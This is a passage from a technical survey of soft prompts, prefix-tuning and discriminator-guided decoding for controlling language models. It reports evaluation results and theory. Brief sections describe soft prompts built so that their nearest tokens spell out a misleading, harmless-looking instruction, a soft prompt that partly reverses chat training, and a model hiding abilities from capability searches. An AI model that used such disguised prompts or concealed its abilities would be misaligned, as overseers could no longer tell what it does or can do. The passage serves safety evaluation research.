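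LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small matrices and adding them to its weights. Comparing ReasonCACHE with LoRA is fairer because both methods learn from the same collection. To reach 50 per cent accuracy, ReasonCACHE needed 59 per cent fewer training examples than LoRA and, in a separate comparison, 46 per cent fewer trained parameters.

For harder questions, Gupta and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on long written solutions. On GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions, ReasonCACHE scored 41.92 per cent, higher than both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Its answers were 34 per cent shorter than the fully fine-tuned model's. With so few questions, the score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a narrow lead could be due to chance. Prompt tuning brought only modest gains across the reasoning tests, which suggests that training vectors in every layer mattered.

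ReasonCACHE left accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, unchanged at about 13 per cent, while LoRA and full fine-tuning lowered it to about 10 per cent. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the training data was the cause, because they had excluded every solution longer than 4,096 tokens and competition problems often need longer ones.

They also offer a theoretical reason why prefixes might do better than LoRA. An attention head can only output mixtures of the values available to it. In a single layer with a fixed input, *m* prefix vectors can add up to *m* new directions to those values. The number LoRA can add is limited by both the rank of its matrices, which developers usually keep small, and the number of independent directions in the input. A short prefix can therefore add fewer new directions than a high-rank LoRA on a long and varied text. The theorem also covers only what each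 method could represent, and training may not find those solutions.

Measurements on the trained prefixes fit this explanation. Typically, 70 to 90 per cent of the magnitude of their values lay outside the directions that the model's own values mainly used. But the advantage over LoRA is not universal. On three classification benchmarks, Wang and colleagues found that prefix-tuning consistently did worse than LoRA with a similar number of trained parameters.

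## Where do soft prompts stop working?

A soft prompt works best when the model can already produce the behaviour the developer wants and the vectors only have to select it. It can fail when the task needs something the model never learned, or when one prompt has to prepare the model for any of several tasks. Coin flips illustrate both limits clearly because the ideal predictions are simple enough to calculate by hand.

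### One coin and two coins

In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained two small networks to predict coin flips. Each sequence came from a coin with its own bias, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so the networks had to estimate the bias from the flips so far. The ideal predictor follows Laplace's rule, which says that after *h* heads in *n* flips, the probability that the next flip is heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2). The networks were a transformer with a single attention layer and an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time.

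The researchers then adapted the networks to a single coin that lands heads 20 per cent of the time, so the ideal prediction is 0.2 for every flip, whatever came before. A soft prompt of six vectors achieved this in both networks, but none of the 64 possible hard prompts of six flips did. Six flips are too few to keep the estimate steady as more flips arrive. By Laplace's rule, a prompt of one head and five tails gives heads a probability of 2/8, or 0.25, and one more head raises it to 0.33. A prompt of 199 heads and 799 tails would give exactly 0.2, and five more heads would raise it only to 0.204.

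The soft prompt therefore worked as well as a much longer hard prompt, by putting the network into internal states that ordinary flips don't produce. The effect lasted beyond the 50 flips in the training sequences, and predictions were only slightly worse at 200.

The second target was an equal mixture of two coins, one landing heads 20 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent. Each sequence came from one coin, and the predictor had to infer which. A head is four times as probable from the second coin as from the first, so after five heads in a row the odds are 4⁵, or 1,024, to 1 in favour of the second coin, and the ideal prediction is very close to 0.80. The table gives the probability of heads on the next flip for this predictor and for Laplace's rule, with no prompt and after two different hard prompts.

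| Flips after the prompt | Ideal for the mixture | No prompt | Prompt of 5 heads, 5 tails | Prompt of 2 heads, 8 tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 head | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| 4 heads, 1 tail | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 5 heads | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.47 |

The prompt with eight tails is good evidence for a coin that favours tails, and five heads can't outweigh it. The balanced prompt is evidence for a fair coin, which is neither of the two coins. With no prompt, the predictor's first prediction is right, but it treats every bias as possible, so its predictions change too slowly when the flips are mixed and overshoot 0.80 after a run of heads.

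This arithmetic doesn't apply to soft prompts, because their vectors need not correspond to any flips, but they also failed to reach the ideal. The best soft prompt improved on the unadapted network, and extending it from 6 to 25 vectors made no real difference. Training all the weights reached the ideal in both networks, and so did LoRA in the transformer.

### Mixtures of tasks and new tasks

Genewein and colleagues draw two general limits from the theory, the first of which concerns mixtures. A prompt acts as evidence, and evidence usually narrows a belief. If the predictor's initial belief about the coin's bias has a single peak or is flat, and is log-concave (a technical condition that the uniform distribution meets), then every hard prompt leaves it with one peak, whereas the mixture requires two separate peaks.

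There are exceptions, such as when the pretraining coins have only two biases, 1/3 and 2/3. A prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would then leave both equally probable. A language model's training text contains many distinct kinds of writing, so it may be closer to this exception than to the evenly spread coins. The limit still suggests one way control could fail. Suppose a developer wants a model to answer very formally or very casually, depending on how the user writes. A soft prompt that produces moderate formality would be wrong for both kinds of user, much as the balanced prompt was wrong for both coins when the pretraining biases were evenly spread.

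The second limit concerns tasks that require behaviour unlike anything the network learned in pretraining. A coin with a bias of 0.37 doesn't count as a new task just because that exact number never came up, since the network learned to handle the whole range. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to judge which tasks are new to a large language model, because nobody has listed its pretraining tasks.

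Soft prompts can evidently produce some behaviour that the model didn't learn in pretraining. In one experiment, soft prompts trained for a transformer with random weights brought its predictions close to the ideal for the two-coin mixture. Performance fell rapidly beyond the 50 flips used in training, however, and the same method had very little effect on an untrained LSTM.

### Does a prefix change what the model attends to?

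In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) trace the weakness to the attention calculation. A prefix does not change the relative weights that a head gives to the input tokens, so a prefix of one vector pushes the head's output towards a fixed point, and the input affects only how far. A longer prefix could push the output in different directions for different inputs, but in the trained prefixes they examined, attention was divided among the prefix vectors in nearly the same way whatever the input was.

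One test used a small transformer with a single attention head that had learned to sort ten digits into ascending order. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85 per cent accuracy, while prefix-tuning scored zero. The head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not make it start with the largest.

A second transformer had learned four tasks: sorting numbers upwards, sorting them downwards, adding one to each and adding two to each. Without a signal, it performed each task about a quarter of the time. A prefix of one vector could select any of the four with at least 90 per cent accuracy. In a deeper model trained on the same tasks, a prefix of 12 vectors also produced a combination absent from its training, sorting upwards and then adding one, with 93 per cent accuracy.

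The prefix failed when the new task required a new skill, replacing each number with a count of how often it occurred. Its accuracy was 1 per cent in the deeper model and zero in the four-layer model. LoRA reached 92 per cent in the four-layer model with the same number of trained parameters, so the prefix's failure was not due to a lack of parameters.

Petrov and colleagues argue that a prefix can change attention in later layers, but only in limited ways. Each term it adds to the attention score depends on one token at a time, whereas fine-tuning can change how the model compares any two tokens. They also note that they mostly studied toy problems, and that large models may have learned enough skills for a prefix to combine in useful ways.

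Wang and colleagues, who introduced PrefixMemory-Tuning, reject this explanation for large models. They took the attention weights in the last layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat, removed the prefix's share and rescaled the rest. The resulting pattern over the real tokens differed markedly from the original model's. They showed this for only one text from each of two datasets, but a broader measurement also supports their view. The internal activations of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had a similarity to the original of 0.998 after LoRA and 0.824 after prefix-tuning with 32 vectors, where 1 means identical. Longer prefixes changed the activations more. Prefix-tuning therefore changed the model a great deal but still performed worse.

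These measurements don't contradict the theorem, which concerns the layer where the prefix acts and assumes that the layer's other inputs stay the same. By the last layer, those inputs have changed many times. The disagreement is about which weakness causes the poor results. Wang and colleagues blame a trade-off between prefix and input, which compete for the same attention, so that when one is long it can leave too little for the other.

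PrefixMemory-Tuning removes the competition by leaving the attention to the input unchanged and adding a separate trained term that depends on the current token's query. The table shows percentage accuracy after training on one example per class.

| Model and task | Prefix-tuning | LoRA | PrefixMemory-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 28 emotions | 5.6 | 36.2 | 45.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, 14 encyclopedia categories | 61.3 | 90.1 | 92.7 |
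| Llama-2-7B, questions about dates | 21.3 | 67.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 28 emotions | 21.2 | 26.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 14 encyclopedia categories | 82.0 | 89.5 | 96.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, questions about dates | 52.0 | 61.4 | 76.6 |

The gains are large, but they don't show how much the trade-off matters on its own, because the new method also replaces the prefix's keys and values with a trained matrix that can push the output in many more directions. Either change could explain the improvement. If the matrix explains it, that would support Petrov and colleagues' view that ordinary prefixes are too limited. Neither the trade-off nor this limit makes prefixes certain to fail, since Gupta and colleagues' prefixes beat LoRA on some reasoning tests after training on far more data.

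### Two examples that no prompt can memorise

In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) proved that, for a single transformer layer that meets some mild conditions, there are two training examples that no soft prompt, however long, can make the layer memorise both of. The two inputs end in the same token, but the required outputs at that token differ.

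A made-up case with two coordinates shows why. Suppose that, without a prompt, the attention output at the shared token is (0, 0) in the first example and (0, 1) in the second, and that the correct answers require (1, 0) and (1, 1). The prompt's contribution depends only on the prompt and the shared token, so it is the same point in both examples. Adding the prompt moves each output part of the way towards that point. The point must therefore lie on the horizontal line through (0, 0) to correct the first output, and on the horizontal line through (0, 1) to correct the second. These lines never meet, so no prompt can correct both.

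The researchers built three such datasets and trained soft prompts on them. Once the prompts reached a certain length, adding more vectors stopped reducing the error. Fine-tuning the part of the layer that follows attention brought the error almost to zero, and so did a small LoRA update to the same part.

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues also proved that some sets of *n* examples require at least *n* prompt vectors in a single layer. The number of parameters that suffices for LoRA grows at the same rate, so the theorem leaves open whether LoRA needs fewer parameters. The two-example proof does not extend to deep networks. For those, they show only that if every layer changes its input gently enough, two different inputs can never produce the same output, so no prompt can make the model give them the same answer. This condition limits how large the prompt's vectors can be, and in a test on a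 7-billion-parameter Llama model the vectors kept growing during training until the loss levelled off.

A specially designed deep transformer can avoid these limits. The same paper proves that there is a transformer that can approximate any function in a broad class of smooth functions, given a suitable prompt. Petrov and colleagues construct a transformer in which a single vector can specify any response to each possible one-token input. The vector acts as a lookup table that the transformer's weights are designed to read. Pretraining isn't designed to produce such weights, though in real models, choosing any vector still allows more continuations than choosing a token. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, trying each of the 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt gave 24,426 different continuations, while varying a single free vector gave at least 46,812.

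*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) gives a more general bound. For any given transformer, a prompt can supply only a limited amount of new information, however long it is. The number of separate items a prompt can store also grows at most linearly with its length. These limits matter more for teaching a model a list of product names than for making its text cheerful, which takes little information if the model can already write that way.

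### Control that fades in long texts

Most early tests of prefixes used outputs of 20 to 50 tokens, too short to show whether control lasts. In *LaPA²*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated texts of up to 512 tokens with GPT-2 Medium and used a classifier to check their topics. The table shows the percentage of texts on the requested topic for three soft-prompt methods. Air-Decoding reweights the next-token probabilities by comparing the predictions under prefixes for different topics.

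| Length in tokens | Plain prefix | Contrastive prefixes | Air-Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 70.8 | 88.7 | 96.2 |
| 128 | 72.8 | 83.3 | 92.1 |
| 256 | 71.3 | 77.3 | 87.0 |
| 512 | 70.3 | 69.2 | 81.2 |

Some soft prompts lose control as the text gets longer. Contrastive prefixes, the method of Qian and colleagues, led a plain prefix by 18 points at 64 tokens and had no lead at 512. The plain prefix hardly declined, but it had less control to lose. Control also weakened within Air-Decoding's 512-token texts, whose first halves matched the topic 88 per cent of the time and second halves 75 per cent. Sentiment showed a similar gap with the hard prompts "Very positive:" and "Very negative:", so the problem isn't limited to trained vectors.

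Yang, Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to attention. The prefix's share of the attention fell roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the text, as it would if every position received equal weight. To counteract this, they increased the prefix's attention scores as the text grew. For a prefix of 20 vectors in a sequence of 500 positions, this multiplies each prefix vector's weight by five before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. If all the original scores were equal, the prefix's share would rise from 4 to 17 per cent.

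At 512 tokens, this raised topic accuracy from 69.2 to 73.9 per cent with contrastive prefixes and from 81.2 to 84.1 per cent with Air-Decoding. The improvement supports the explanation, but it recovered only about a fifth to a quarter of the accuracy the methods had lost between 64 and 512 tokens, so some of the decline may have causes other than attention. Keeping the text on topic also made it less fluent, with perplexity rising from about 23 to 33 in both cases.

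### Vectors that resemble the wrong words

The obvious way to inspect a soft prompt is to look up the token closest to each vector. Lester and colleagues found that this gave related words but no readable instruction. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) showed that the result can also be readable but misleading.

Researchers trained soft prompts for GPT-2 Large on five classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review was positive. They optimised the prompt vectors both for low loss on the task and for closeness to the embeddings of a chosen, unrelated text. They used 62 such texts, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences from the web and other sources. On film reviews, accuracy fell only from 92.4 to 91.9 per cent, while the tokens nearest to the trained vectors reproduced the chosen text almost perfectly. On four of the five tasks, the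 overlap with the chosen text was at least 94 per cent and the relative loss of accuracy was no more than about 2 per cent.

A vector has hundreds of coordinates, and it can move a long way in many directions before a different token becomes the closest. That movement affects the model's output but doesn't change the result of the lookup. Longer prompts and larger models leave more room for such movement, and both made it easier to match the chosen text without losing accuracy, which was hard with only four vectors.

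These prompts were designed to mislead, and an ordinary soft prompt may be less misleading. But the nearest tokens still can't serve as a safety check, because, as Khashabi and colleagues warn, someone could distribute a harmful soft prompt whose nearest tokens spell out a harmless instruction. The only reliable way to find out what a soft prompt does is to run the model with it on a wide range of inputs.

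### Training, reuse and access

Two training runs on the same data can produce quite different soft prompts, because the loss has many low points and the starting vectors influence which one training finds. The starting vectors matter most when there is little data. Li and Liang found that prefixes then did much better if they started as the activations of real words rather than as random values. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) report in *Revisiting Prefix-tuning* that prefix-tuning needs fewer examples when each key and its value come from the same underlying numbers than when training adjusts them separately. This may explain why Li and Liang's temporary network helped.

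Soft prompts can also overfit, as Li and Liang found with their longest prefixes. They can fit their training conditions too closely as well, as happened with the untrained transformer, whose predictions collapsed soon after the fiftieth flip. A developer who trains on short replies should therefore test on long ones.

A soft prompt generally works only with the model it was trained on, while a text prompt can be pasted into any language model. If the old model has embeddings of 4,096 numbers and the new one has embeddings of 5,120, the vectors don't fit. Even when the sizes match, the same vectors will generally have a different effect in the new model, because they were trained to suit the old one. Genewein and colleagues describe transfer between models as an open question and suggest that extra constraints during training might help. For now, a company that changes its model will probably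 have to retrain its soft prompts.

Training a soft prompt requires access to the model's weights, to calculate the gradients, and to its input embeddings, to insert the vectors. A customer who can only send text to a commercial model has neither, so the provider would have to train the soft prompt for them.

### Measuring a behaviour by the prompt it needs

*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) uses the limits of soft prompts to measure how accessible a behaviour is to a model. Nordby proposes counting the fewest trained vectors that bring the loss on a task below a chosen threshold. A behaviour that needs only one vector is easily accessible, while one that needs hundreds is remote. When there is no obvious threshold, Nordby looks for the point at which more vectors stop helping.

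The method is meant for safety testing. An evaluator who fails to find a prompt that makes a model do something dangerous can't conclude that no such prompt exists. Gradient descent searches much more thoroughly than a person typing requests, and a model would have difficulty hiding an ability from a search that uses its own weights.

Nordby tested the idea on small open models called Pythia. The table shows the loss of the 160-million-parameter version with soft prompts of different lengths. Losses on different tasks are not comparable, so the useful measure is how quickly the loss falls along each row.

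| Task | No soft prompt | 1 vector | 4 vectors | 16 vectors | 64 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat one token | 23.5 | 0.18 | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat a phrase of nine tokens | 16.3 | 4.04 | 1.92 | 0.37 | 0.004 |
| Find a path through a grid | 3.80 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Predict chess moves | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |

Repeating a token is almost trivial for the model, but its loss on chess was still falling when the soft prompt reached 1,024 vectors. At that length the loss was 0.91, and the model still struggled to produce legal moves. The prompt had probably taught it the format of chess notation but little about the game.

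To test how thoroughly chat training had changed a model, Nordby trained soft prompts to make the chat version of the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama predict ordinary web text like its base version. A soft prompt of 64 vectors partly reversed the effect of chat training without changing the model's weights. It lowered the chat model's loss from 2.334 to 2.294, close to the 2.285 of the base model with a soft prompt of the same length. The chat model still tended to write dialogues, but it was more willing to play a questionable assistant.

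A high vector count may mean only that training went badly. On the path-finding task, 64 vectors did worse than 16, probably because Nordby lacked the computing power to finish training. Counts are also hard to compare between models, since each vector in a larger model usually contains more numbers. A low count doesn't prove that the model learned the behaviour in pretraining, because Genewein and colleagues needed only six vectors to make a transformer with random weights predict coin flips well.

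## How does a trained discriminator steer generation?

Guided decoding uses a trained discriminator to steer the model at every token. Before the program picks a token, the discriminator estimates how likely each candidate is to lead to a text with the desired attribute, and the program raises or lowers the candidates' probabilities accordingly. A soft prompt, by contrast, enters the model only once, before the text begins, and its influence can fade as the text grows.

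### The rule for a single token

Write x_<t for the text so far and x_≤t for the same text with one more token, x_t. Bayes' rule then gives

p(x_t | x_<t, a) = p(x_t | x_<t) · p(a | x_≤t) / p(a | x_<t)

The first factor is the model's own probability for the token. The second is the chance that the finished text will have the attribute if the model adds this token and then continues as usual. The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so the program only has to multiply the two factors and rescale the products to sum to one.

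Suppose a review must be positive and begins "The film was". The table shows three candidates, with invented numbers.

| Next token | Base probability | Score | Product | Result | Result with scores cubed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| fine | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| awful | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.001 |

If the discriminator is exact on unfinished text, this rule gives exactly the distribution the user wants. When the formula is multiplied over a whole text, the denominator at each step cancels the score from the previous step, leaving p(x) p(a | x) / p(a). Working token by token therefore introduces no error of its own, and the difficulty is in estimating the score.

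A discriminator that rates only the words so far can be badly wrong. "I expected this film to be awful" sounds negative on its own but often opens a favourable review, so "awful" may deserve a high score there when the goal is a favourable review.

Raising the scores to a power makes the control stronger. Cubing them increases the probability of "great" from 0.39 to 0.70, but it also reduces variety. Without control, the choice among the three tokens has a perplexity of 2.8. The plain scores reduce this to 2.4 and the cubed scores to 1.9. Even with a perfect discriminator, the program no longer samples from p(x | a) when the scores are cubed.

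### PPLM and FUDGE

PPLM, an early system introduced in *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019), steers GPT-2 by changing its activations instead of multiplying its output probabilities. At each token, a small added classifier uses the model's activations to estimate the chance that the text has the desired attribute. A backward pass then computes how to change the stored keys and values of earlier tokens to raise that chance. PPLM usually makes 3 to 10 such changes, runs the model again and picks a token from the new probabilities. To keep the text fluent, it penalises divergence from the original next-token distribution and mixes the old probabilities with the new ones.

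The classifier needs very little training. The sentiment classifier was a single layer with about a thousand parameters per attribute, trained on labelled film reviews, and topic control used only a list of words. Human raters found 46.9 per cent of the controlled texts on topic, compared with 11.1 per cent of ordinary GPT-2 texts. Sentiment accuracy rose from 19.3 to 39.6 per cent, but the fluency rating fell from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5.

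Yang and Klein (2021) applied the token-level rule directly in *FUDGE*. They trained a classifier to predict, from every prefix of each training text, whether the complete text would have the attribute. For poetry and topic control, the training texts were 10 million samples from GPT-2 itself. This suits the rule because the score should reflect how GPT-2 would continue a prefix, and people might continue it differently.

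Scoring the whole vocabulary at every step would be slow, so FUDGE scores only the model's 200 most probable tokens. Its classifiers were also much smaller than GPT-2. FUDGE generated 420 texts in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours.

In one test, FUDGE completed the closing couplet of each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, given the first line. The second line had to be in iambic pentameter, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. Yang and Klein trained a classifier for each requirement and added the logarithms of their scores, which is correct if the requirements are independent given the text so far. According to a rule-based checker, 44 per cent of FUDGE's lines met all three requirements, compared with 21 per cent for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and none for PPLM or uncontrolled GPT-2. Shakespeare's lines scored 45 per cent, because the checker rejected archaic pronunciations and loose rhymes.

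The classifiers' ability to look ahead helped FUDGE end a line with "pretty clear" to rhyme with "fear". If it had written "clear" earlier, the line would have been too short.

FUDGE had a weaker effect on formality in translations from Spanish. With a translation model fine-tuned on similar conversations, it kept the meaning but raised the average formality score only from 0.41 to 0.48. BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, stayed almost unchanged at 22. A separate model that rewrote the finished translations reached a formality score of 0.97, but it lost much of the meaning, so BLEU fell to 9.6.

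### Language models as discriminators

An ordinary classifier has to read every candidate token separately. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, found a way to score the whole vocabulary at once. They fine-tuned a medium-sized GPT-2 on labelled texts, each preceded by a control code for its label. To score the next token, they ran this model twice on the text so far, once with the code for the desired attribute and once with the code for its opposite, ā. If both labels are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

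p(a | x) = p(x | a) / [p(x | a) + p(x | ā)]

At the start of a text, a token with a probability of 0.03 under the positive code and 0.01 under the negative code scores 0.75. A word such as "cinematic", which is common in both positive and negative film reviews, scores about 0.5. Features shared by the two kinds of training text therefore largely cancel out, so the attribute can carry over to other subjects.

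Krause and colleagues tested this by guiding a larger GPT-2 to continue passages from books. Raters scored positivity from 1 to 5, and uncontrolled text averaged 3.18. GeDi raised this to 3.65 or lowered it to 1.98, depending on the control code, while PPLM reached 3.53 and 2.62. Raters thought 61 to 65 per cent of passages resembled film reviews when the fine-tuned model wrote them itself, compared with 2 to 7 per cent when it only guided the larger model.

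DExperts also compares two fine-tuned models, but it uses their predictions without first turning them into a classification. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, trained an expert on text with the desired attribute and an anti-expert on text with the opposite one. If z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, the new logits are

z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

DExperts multiplies each token's base probability by (p⁺/p⁻)^α, where p⁺ and p⁻ are the token's probabilities under the expert and the anti-expert, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. With α = 2, a token three times as probable under the expert as under the anti-expert has its probability multiplied by nine before rescaling. GeDi averages its evidence over the length of the text, so a single token counts for less as the text grows. DExperts applies the full ratio at every token, which may partly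 explain why it avoided toxic text better than GeDi did.

For toxicity, the expert learned from 1.4 million harmless online comments and the anti-expert from 160,000 toxic ones. Liu and colleagues generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts, but tested PPLM on only a tenth of the prompts because it was slow. The table shows the percentage of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation and the perplexity of the text. The times for generating 20 tokens come from *DisCup* (Zhang and Song, 2022). All the figures are for GPT-2 Large.

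| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation (%) | Perplexity | Seconds for 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 52.0 | 25.5 | 0.78 |
| PPLM | 51.8 | 32.6 | 37.39 |
| GeDi | 21.7 | 60.0 | 1.86 |
| DExperts | 12.8 | 32.4 | 2.54 |

Steering depended on the contrast between the expert and the anti-expert. When the expert generated text alone, 46.4 per cent of prompts still led to a toxic continuation. With only the anti-expert, 19.1 per cent did, but perplexity rose to 52. Avoiding one sentiment also did little to produce its opposite. On prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively, steering away from negative text gave a positive continuation only 4 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent when both models were used.

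DExperts can also work with little data and limited access to the model. About 650 toxic comments, with matching harmless text, were enough to reduce toxicity to roughly GeDi's level. On a small version of GPT-3, the method cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 51.5 to 11.1 per cent, although OpenAI revealed only the 100 most probable tokens at each step.

Human raters found a smaller difference in toxicity than the automatic score showed. When they compared single continuations, they rated DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10 per cent more often than they rated it more toxic. Most continuations of a harmless prompt are harmless, so often neither of the two is clearly less toxic. Developers ran most of these tests on their own systems, using base models from 2019 and 2020. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*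 (2026) compares systems more evenly.

### Choosing among finished texts

A discriminator can also score complete texts instead of fragments. In best-of-*n* selection, the model generates *n* texts and the program keeps the one with the highest score. The developer doesn't need access to the model's probabilities.

The number of texts a program must draw to find a suitable one depends on how often the model produces one unaided. If 5 per cent of texts qualify, the program needs 20 on average. If it is limited to 20, it fails 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰), and reducing this to 5 per cent takes 59 texts.

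Best-of-n sampling shifts the model's distribution by a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 2.05 for 20 texts. Guaranteeing an attribute that 5 per cent of texts have requires a divergence of at least log 20, or 3.0. Best-of-20 stays below that because sometimes none of the 20 texts has the attribute.

Selecting the best of several generated texts works best for attributes that the model already produces fairly often. When Dathathri and colleagues did this with ordinary GPT-2 texts, accuracy rose from 19.3 to 41.5 per cent on sentiment, but only from 11.1 to 15.8 per cent on topic. With PPLM texts, selection gave 73.7 per cent on sentiment and 51.7 per cent on topic. The two methods worked well together because PPLM made suitable texts more common, which left more of them to select from.

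Selection can apply to part of a text as well as the whole. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a sampler that draws both complete responses and new endings from a frozen model. The sampler is meant to produce a distribution that favours high scores but stays close to the model's original one.

### Learning the value of an unfinished text

The discriminator's score on a fragment is an example of a value in reinforcement learning. The value of an unfinished text is the average reward over the model's completions of it, where a reward is any number that rates a finished text. If the reward is 1 for texts that have the attribute and 0 for the rest, the value is exactly p(a | x_≤t). Rewards can also measure qualities that vary by degree, such as helpfulness or length.

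Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, asked which next-token distribution gives the best balance between higher value and small KL divergence from the original model. They proved that the best choice makes each token's probability proportional to

p(x_t | x_<t) · e^(λV(x_≤t))

where V is the value and λ sets the strength. In the film-review example, λ = 5 gives "great" 0.73, "fine" 0.25 and "awful" 0.02. This differs from multiplying by the score, which would remove a token with no chance of success. Here such a token keeps some probability, since e⁰ is 1.

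A value model can learn as FUDGE's classifier does, by predicting the final reward from every fragment. Mudgal and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this training leads towards the correct values if the texts come from the base model. They also used a second method, based on the fact that a fragment's value equals the average of the values after each possible next token, weighted by that token's probability. In the example, the value of "The film was" is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.46. Training the value model to satisfy this equation lets it learn from texts that the base model didn't write.

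They then combined values with selection. The model writes several short continuations of, say, 32 tokens, the program keeps the one with the highest value, and the model continues from there. When the aim was longer replies, choosing among 6 continuations at a time gave about the same length and divergence as choosing among 50 complete replies. The user also sees text sooner, because the program doesn't have to wait for every reply to finish.

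The results were weaker for helpful and harmless replies. Adjusting single tokens helped little. Choosing among short continuations helped considerably, but less than best-of-n on complete replies. The value model may have been too inaccurate. Given two replies, it identified the one people preferred only 63 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the reward model it had learned from.

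The value model transferred to a larger language model without retraining. Users can also change the mix of rewards during generation. When steering towards helpfulness made replies longer, Mudgal and colleagues subtracted a reward for length, which restored the original length but reduced helpfulness somewhat.

More recent work supports training on unfinished text. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares its value model with ARGS, an earlier method that scores fragments using a reward model meant for complete replies. On general instructions, ARGS lowered the average score of Qwen3-1.7B from 1.81 to −9.57, while the new value model raised it to 5.53. A separate reward model produced these scores on 100 prompts, so they are only indirect evidence of what people would prefer.

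Hu and colleagues also changed how the value model learns. The ordinary method gives every fragment of a reply the same target, so a good opening to a bad reply counts as bad. They required only the average of the fragments' values to match the reply's reward, which raised the score from 3.13 to 5.53. Mudgal and colleagues proved that the ordinary method's target is right on average, but one reply per prompt gives a very noisy estimate of it. The new method constrains individual values less, since values of 0.2 and 1.0 fit a reward of 0.6 as well as two values of 0.6 do.

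Steering every token may also be unnecessary. Hu and colleagues consulted the value model only where the language model was uncertain about the next token. Steering 20 to 80 per cent of tokens gave the best balance of quality and computation. Steering 20 per cent was sometimes enough for Qwen3 base models to match or beat their instruction-tuned versions.

Exponential reweighting can also change texts that would have been fine anyway. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) instead remove every token whose value is below a threshold *c* and keep the relative probabilities of the rest. In the film-review example, a threshold of 0.3 removes "awful" and gives "great" a probability of 0.29 and "fine" 0.71.

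With exact values, they can limit how often the filter interferes with a text that would have been safe. If the model answers a share *p* of the time safely on every prompt, at most

[c / (1 − c)] · [(1 − p) / p]

of the safe texts ever fall below the threshold. For p = 0.95, this is 5 per cent at a threshold of 0.5 and 21 per cent at 0.8. A learned value model breaks the guarantee, so Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold using a separate sample of safe texts. They report better safety, helpfulness and similarity to the original model than earlier methods achieved.

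The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes systems that search further ahead, using a value model to guide them through a tree of possible continuations. Errors can build up over many tokens, so *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proposes occasionally erasing some of the text and trying again. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026), value models became more accurate when they could read other attempts at the same prompt and the rewards those attempts received. That work is about training language models, but it suggests that examples in a prompt could also improve a discriminator.

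### Combining discriminators and prompts

Guided decoding adds computation for every token generated. Zhang and Song's method, DisCup, moves that computation into training by using a discriminator to train a soft prompt of about ten vectors. At each position in a training text, the discriminator scores the frozen GPT-2's most probable next tokens. Gradient descent then adjusts the vectors to make high-scoring tokens more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. After training, the developer can discard the discriminator. Generating 20 tokens with DisCup took 0.94 seconds, compared with 0.78 for GPT-2 alone.

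DisCup also carried over less vocabulary from its training data than ordinary prompt tuning did. After training on film reviews, an ordinary soft prompt for positive sentiment put words typical of those reviews into 70 per cent of its texts, even when the opening was about another subject. With DisCup the figure was 3 per cent, probably because it learns from the next words GPT-2 suggests rather than those the reviewers wrote. On prompts that GPT-2 tended to continue negatively, 65 per cent of DisCup's texts were positive, compared with 41 per cent for the ordinary soft prompt and 36 per cent for DExperts.

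The soft prompt also kept the text more fluent than using a discriminator directly did. When Zhang and Song reweighted tokens with a discriminator during generation, average toxicity was 0.062 but perplexity was 355. DisCup had almost the same toxicity, 0.064, with a perplexity of 40. However, the soft prompt's strength is fixed during training, whereas a reweighting exponent can be changed for every request.

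A hybrid can also keep adjusting its guidance as the text develops. *Toward Stable Value Alignment* (2026) pairs a frozen model with a separate module that assesses the text and supplies extra vectors during generation. The guidance is meant to be stronger when the text drifts from the desired values and weaker otherwise.

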